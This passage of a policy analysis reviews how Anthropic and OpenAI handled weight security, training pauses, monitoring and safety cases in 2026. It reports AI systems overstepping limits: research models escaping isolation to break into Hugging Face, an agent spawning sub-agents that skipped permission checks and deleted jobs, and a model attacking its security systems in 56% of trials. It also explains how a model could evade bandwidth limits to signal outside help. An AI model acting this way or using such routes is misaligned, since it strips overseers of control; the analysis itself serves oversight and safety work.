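Critics of the rewrite object most to Anthropic's control over its own standard. Zvi Mowshowitz saw "almost no meaningful commitments" left on releasing models. He complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. He accepted that nobody can know all the red lines in advance, but thought it was a bad sign if a company could not name any.

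The timing strengthens this criticism. A promise to pause was easy to keep while Anthropic's models were far from the thresholds, and the company withdrew it when it could no longer confidently say how far away they were. Other developers and governments may reasonably conclude that developers are likely to drop a voluntary condition on training once it becomes burdensome.

Anthropic's main defence in the policy is that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened. The second policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and used the exception if needed.

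A better defence is that the exception and the undefined levels had already made the old promise unreliable. If Anthropic would probably have amended the rule before letting it stop a training run for years, it is more honest to say so in advance than under pressure, when a model is half trained. Outsiders can then plan around what the company will actually do. Anthropic also argues that reports on the gaps in its security may persuade governments to act.

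This defence justifies giving up a promise that Anthropic expected to break. It is weaker for ASL-3, where the company had kept its promise, or at least believed it had.

Mowshowitz thought the most important of the softer commitments were the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board or the Trust could block a big advance. He expected Anthropic mostly to do what it believed was right, and saw little in its list of plans that would constrain it.

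### Security goals without a penalty

Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, because staff had to finish them before launching or training new models. The Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure through publicity. Anthropic calls its targets "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It will report whether it meets them and try to avoid weakening a target simply because it can't meet it.

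As of 19 October 2026, two of the dated goals were directly relevant to weight theft. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aimed to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. By 1 July 2027, it aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It had just added the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying computing platform to that list because it was building more data centres.

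In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It might therefore have the models that most need protecting some months before the target date for its broadest security goal. A condition on training would require the security to be in place before those models were trained.

Anthropic launched its most ambitious security work so far, a pair of "moonshot" projects, around its target date of 1 April 2026. In one, staff would build a small mock-up of a research environment with extreme security, including isolated networks, to find out how much these measures slowed their work. They would first list the components needed, with rough costs and timelines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company moved the deadline for this first phase from 15 May to 30 September so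 staff could work on the broader security improvements instead.

In October, Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built prototype environments, tested real workloads in them, listed the controls it needed and begun putting some of those controls into production. It had given little attention to the corresponding physical security. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon, but set no date. This plan would leave the checkpoints saved during training for later.

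In the other project, staff built a system that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would help reveal that someone had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop a thief from copying one.

Missing a Roadmap target had no effect on what Anthropic was allowed to train. The Roadmap has evidently prompted some work, and Anthropic met one goal, on finding ways around its misuse filters, nearly three months early. The company may well have been right to move another goal's deadline to work on more urgent improvements.

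### Weight theft in the Risk Reports

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The reports cover models already in use, including some that only staff can use, so outsiders learn about a risk after it exists. If Anthropic recognises that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it promises a separate analysis within 30 days.

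The second report came out on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic had no plans to release. A rule about release would not have applied to Model 2, although someone could still steal its weights.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, summarises the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's report. In the appendix, Anthropic repeats that ASL-3 security does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new methods. Anthropic says no leading developer, including itself, can yet stop such attackers.

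Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences. And as it makes its models harder to misuse or distill through the normal service, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, because a stolen copy can be run without the misuse filters.

The appendix lists ten controls. Anthropic had described some of them in May 2025, such as bandwidth limits and two-person approval. Others include making administrators of its cloud systems log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but redacted the caveats and did not say which six they apply to. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any of the caveats describes a serious limitation.

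The report also shows that Anthropic was far from monitoring everything. Anthropic was not logging the AI use of one employee, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. A similar gap could hide a theft, because copying a file leaves no such obvious damage.

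In another incident, contractors obtained a key that let them use one of Anthropic's most capable models for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself. Outsiders do seem to know more about the company's weaknesses than under the old policy. But Anthropic can still keep training even if a report reveals a serious weakness in weight security.

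### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect the weights of unreleased models, including those still in training, from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. But each company chooses its own level of security, and it has to stop training over weak security only if its framework says so. It can lower the level if it publishes the change and its reasons.

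New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a condition on training. Companies that sign it promise to protect their models and to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable, but signing is voluntary and each company judges its own risks. None of the three sets a fixed level of weight security that a developer must reach before training a model.

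California's SB 53 could have made Anthropic's old promise harder to break if the company had included that promise in the framework the law requires it to follow. But Anthropic covers such laws in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it is uncertain whether the state could enforce the policy's promises.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The incentive is probably weak in this case, because the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of halting a large training run.

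### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its newest model by at least six weeks, using the freedom to pause that the company had kept. He said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

News reports disagree about whether Anthropic delayed the model's release or its training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the public release and limits on use by employees. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to the release. But *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the training itself. Only a delay to training would prevent a more capable checkpoint from being created.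 The passages that Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay are about release and internal use, which favours the account of a delayed release.

The reasons Johnson gives have little to do with theft. Anthropic worried that people would misuse the model, or that it would take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Limiting employees' use of the model might reduce the chance of theft, but only a little.

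In the essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", and argued for slowing it. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested governments could either limit the computing power used for AI research or block the training and release of new models until developers had built matching safeguards. Amodei preferred the second, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He also suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause was warranted.

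This proposal is close to the rule that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would apply to every developer and the government would enforce it. It is consistent with Anthropic's objection to being bound alone, but less so with the company's complaint about unclear tests, because a federal centre would have to use the same ambiguous evidence to decide when to stop a training run.

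## OpenAI stops training to secure its research systems (July to December 2026)

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and again from 20 September to 1 October. Research models had got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet, and in July they also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same months, OpenAI decided that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the only level at which the company's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt in development.

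OpenAI was mainly trying to keep its models in. It published very little about keeping thieves out.

### The summer pause

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI barred frontier models in its research clusters from any job in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

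OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed two larger steps. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller runs, tests and product work continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

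The main model in the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

### Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra had played no part in the July incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause any internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios, this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its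 own models over cyber risks.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but its training data might have included some of the answers, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

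A model with these skills might also breach the systems that guard its own weights, so the Critical rating matters for weight security as well as for the security of other computers.

### Conditions for resuming and their cost

OpenAI set three kinds of condition for restarting the work it had stopped. The first was isolation. Jobs that ran model-written code needed stronger sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what the code can reach. Riskier jobs also needed network controls that would hold even if a model took over one job or supporting service. Staff removed shared services that might contain flaws and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. Work with Astra had to meet the strictest requirements. OpenAI moved safety research to the new systems first, and many Astra jobs were still waiting to move on 18 August.

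The second was monitoring. Until then OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools, and for every use of Astra with tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

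OpenAI also wanted better evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and accept human oversight. Before the largest run, staff used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. In one test, they gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of trials and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test itself and did not say what result would have kept the run on hold.

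The largest run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of it because the model has to attempt many tasks. If inference accounts for three quarters of the computing in a run, monitoring adds about 15% to the total (0.2 × 0.75), and a 60-day run takes 69 days unless the company adds chips. Every run needs this extra computing, so over a year or two it could easily exceed the computing time lost to the pauses.

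OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the engineering work, but gave no figure. According to Forlini, experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model again gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, the new monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Staff then took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the August rule for serious alerts applied, they should have stopped it within about half an hour unless they could show that the alarm was false.

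OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers. The pause presumably included the run it had restarted in August. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the pause lasted 11 days.

The public learned late of both the pause and the resumption. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported the pause on 29 September, nine days after it began. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models. Training had by then been running again for three weeks.

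Since the pause, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without an internet connection. It described the new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find weak points first. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A central tool called Control Room can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no off switch.

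The automatic stop is probably the more important change. Most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order, so a faster switch would not have shortened it much.

### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, while the second pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines for future training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

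*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill people. OpenAI cites aviation and nuclear power as examples, and admits that it can't yet match their rigour because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. OpenAI applies the idea to training as well as release, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had suggested.

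The most detailed account of the guidelines comes from 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The process has several steps:

1. The training team argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are good enough for the run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
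3. Senior reviewers read both. They include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff later find a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, they start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents.

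The guidelines require an argument in favour of every frontier reinforcement learning run, even if no test has found anything dangerous, whereas the security clauses that companies wrote between 2023 and 2025 let training continue until tests showed that a model might have crossed a threshold. The head of safety also has a veto, a power that critics of the first Preparedness Framework had asked for. But OpenAI set no fixed standard for these arguments, and all the reviewers work for the company.

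The guidelines leave two gaps in weight security. They cover reinforcement learning, but a model can be worth stealing by the end of pretraining. The three technical subjects of a safety case also don't include protection against human thieves, so a team could complete its safety case without showing who can copy the weights, although hardening the research systems should help against thieves too.

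OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice that autumn, and wrote "should" where a binding policy would say "must".

### Whether the framework required the pauses

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, and its framework did not clearly require any of these stoppages. The case that it required one is strongest for the restrictions that followed the first judgement on Astra.

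| What OpenAI stopped | When | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | From July, lifted case by case | No |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | No |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August | Arguably |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Arguably, after 7 August |
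| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Possibly |

The two-week pause started too early for the Critical rule to have caused it. It was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by 4 August, but OpenAI did not reach its first conclusion about Astra until the night of 6 August. Until then the company had rated its models no higher than High in cybersecurity. The framework requires security controls during development at High, but a halt only at Critical.

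OpenAI's explanations are not quite consistent. According to Forlini, it told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems.

The framework's Critical rule, which is relevant from 7 August, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for the Critical level. OpenAI did less than this wording suggests. It slowed Astra down and stopped some of the work, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that other development would continue.

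OpenAI could defend this in two ways. It could argue that the rule applies only to a model that has reached the Critical level, and that it had only failed to rule that level out. This argument is a little awkward, because OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent a High rating on the basis of similar doubts. Alternatively, it may have considered its new controls to be the missing Critical standard, in which case the halt ended as soon as staff had written them down. But OpenAI did not present the August controls as that standard. It published its fullest statement of what a Critical cyber model needs on 1 September, four days after the largest run had restarted.

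Before the September pause, OpenAI had declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's framework also requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so an isolation failure could count as a breach. The framework doesn't require training to stop after such a breach, and OpenAI made that decision itself.

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. In late September the company was still working on a framework to make its new training rules official. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November, and the document of 18 November describes current practice without replacing the old text. The halt rule of April 2025 therefore seems to have remained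 in force without a published Critical standard.

It is also unclear whether that rule is legally enforceable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it complies with California's law and the EU's code. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, and it could argue that the halt is one of them.

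### Keeping models in and keeping thieves out

OpenAI said its safeguards for Astra had to cover two dangers: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. It noted that the second danger applies during development as well as after release. Neither the August post nor the September one discusses theft of the weights.

The protections OpenAI listed against malicious users do not work on a stolen copy of the model. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a thief with the weights could train those refusals away. Astra's good behaviour in the test with hard hacking tasks makes it less likely to steal its own weights, but does not stop a person from stealing them.

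Pausing training did not protect the existing Astra checkpoints. OpenAI may well have tightened control over them, since the Critical rule also covers security controls, but it did not say so.

Isolation and weight security overlap most when the model itself could steal its weights. OpenAI's framework lists the hacking of OpenAI's own infrastructure among the dangers of a Critical cyber model. A model that could do this, and was inclined to, might copy its weights to outside computers. Yet the framework treats a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it that would stop training. Weak isolation therefore also weakens weight security, even though the rules handle the two separately.

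A model could also help a human thief. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account could ask an internal model to look for a route to the weights. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security might have to hold even if the model cooperated with the thieves. Of the measures OpenAI announced, monitoring the model's actions and tightening permissions would help most against this kind of theft.

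An offline network guards against both dangers, because neither a model nor an intruder can send anything out of it. Limiting outgoing bandwidth guards only against theft. A limit of one megabyte a second would delay a thief for weeks, but a model could still send a ten-kilobyte message in a hundredth of a second, and ten kilobytes is more than enough to contact an outside system and ask for help.

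Response times also matter for both. The connection in September was limited, so it probably couldn't have been used to move a large file. But over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, two and a half hours is long enough to copy more than half of a two-terabyte model, or all of it in compressed form.

The two otherwise have little in common. Control Room stops a model from producing output, but a thief needs only the weights file, which can be copied while the model is switched off. An employee can carry a storage drive out of a perfectly isolated laboratory. In July, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, the models did damage outside the company without any weights leaving it.

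Isolation also ends sooner than the need to protect the weights. Once OpenAI's own staff start using a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, and from then on relies more on alignment and monitoring, watching especially for attempts to move confidential data out. The weights need protection against theft from the first capable checkpoint until they are no longer worth stealing.

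### Supporters, critics and rivals

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the summer pause a positive sign. She argued that a slowdown should last long enough for a company to meet reasonable safety standards, not for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

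Toner's view fits a condition on training well, because under such a condition work resumes when the safeguards are ready. OpenAI published too little for outsiders to tell whether that was why training resumed on 28 August or 1 October. Forlini made a similar complaint in August, before the company had released its full report on the July incident. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that closely watching what agents do was "101 of agent monitoring", a basic step that OpenAI should already have taken.

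David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and criticised the company in The Atlantic on 3 October. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that leading AI companies needed the discipline of a nuclear plant. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security.

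His criticism applies to the new guidelines, since dissenting reports are useful only if staff feel free to write them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

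OpenAI's rivals also had security problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had described similar incidents. It also cited 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded during cyber tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. In February, Anthropic had dropped its duty to pause over weak security, though it could still choose to. The leading companies signed a joint letter in favour of "pacing" AI development, but Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

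OpenAI has since asked for rules that would bind its competitors too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Its next proposal would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before taking its models past each agreed level of ability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis from 1 December. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and described its own pauses as setting it back in this way. It wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify what level of ability would trigger the check or how a developer would pass it.
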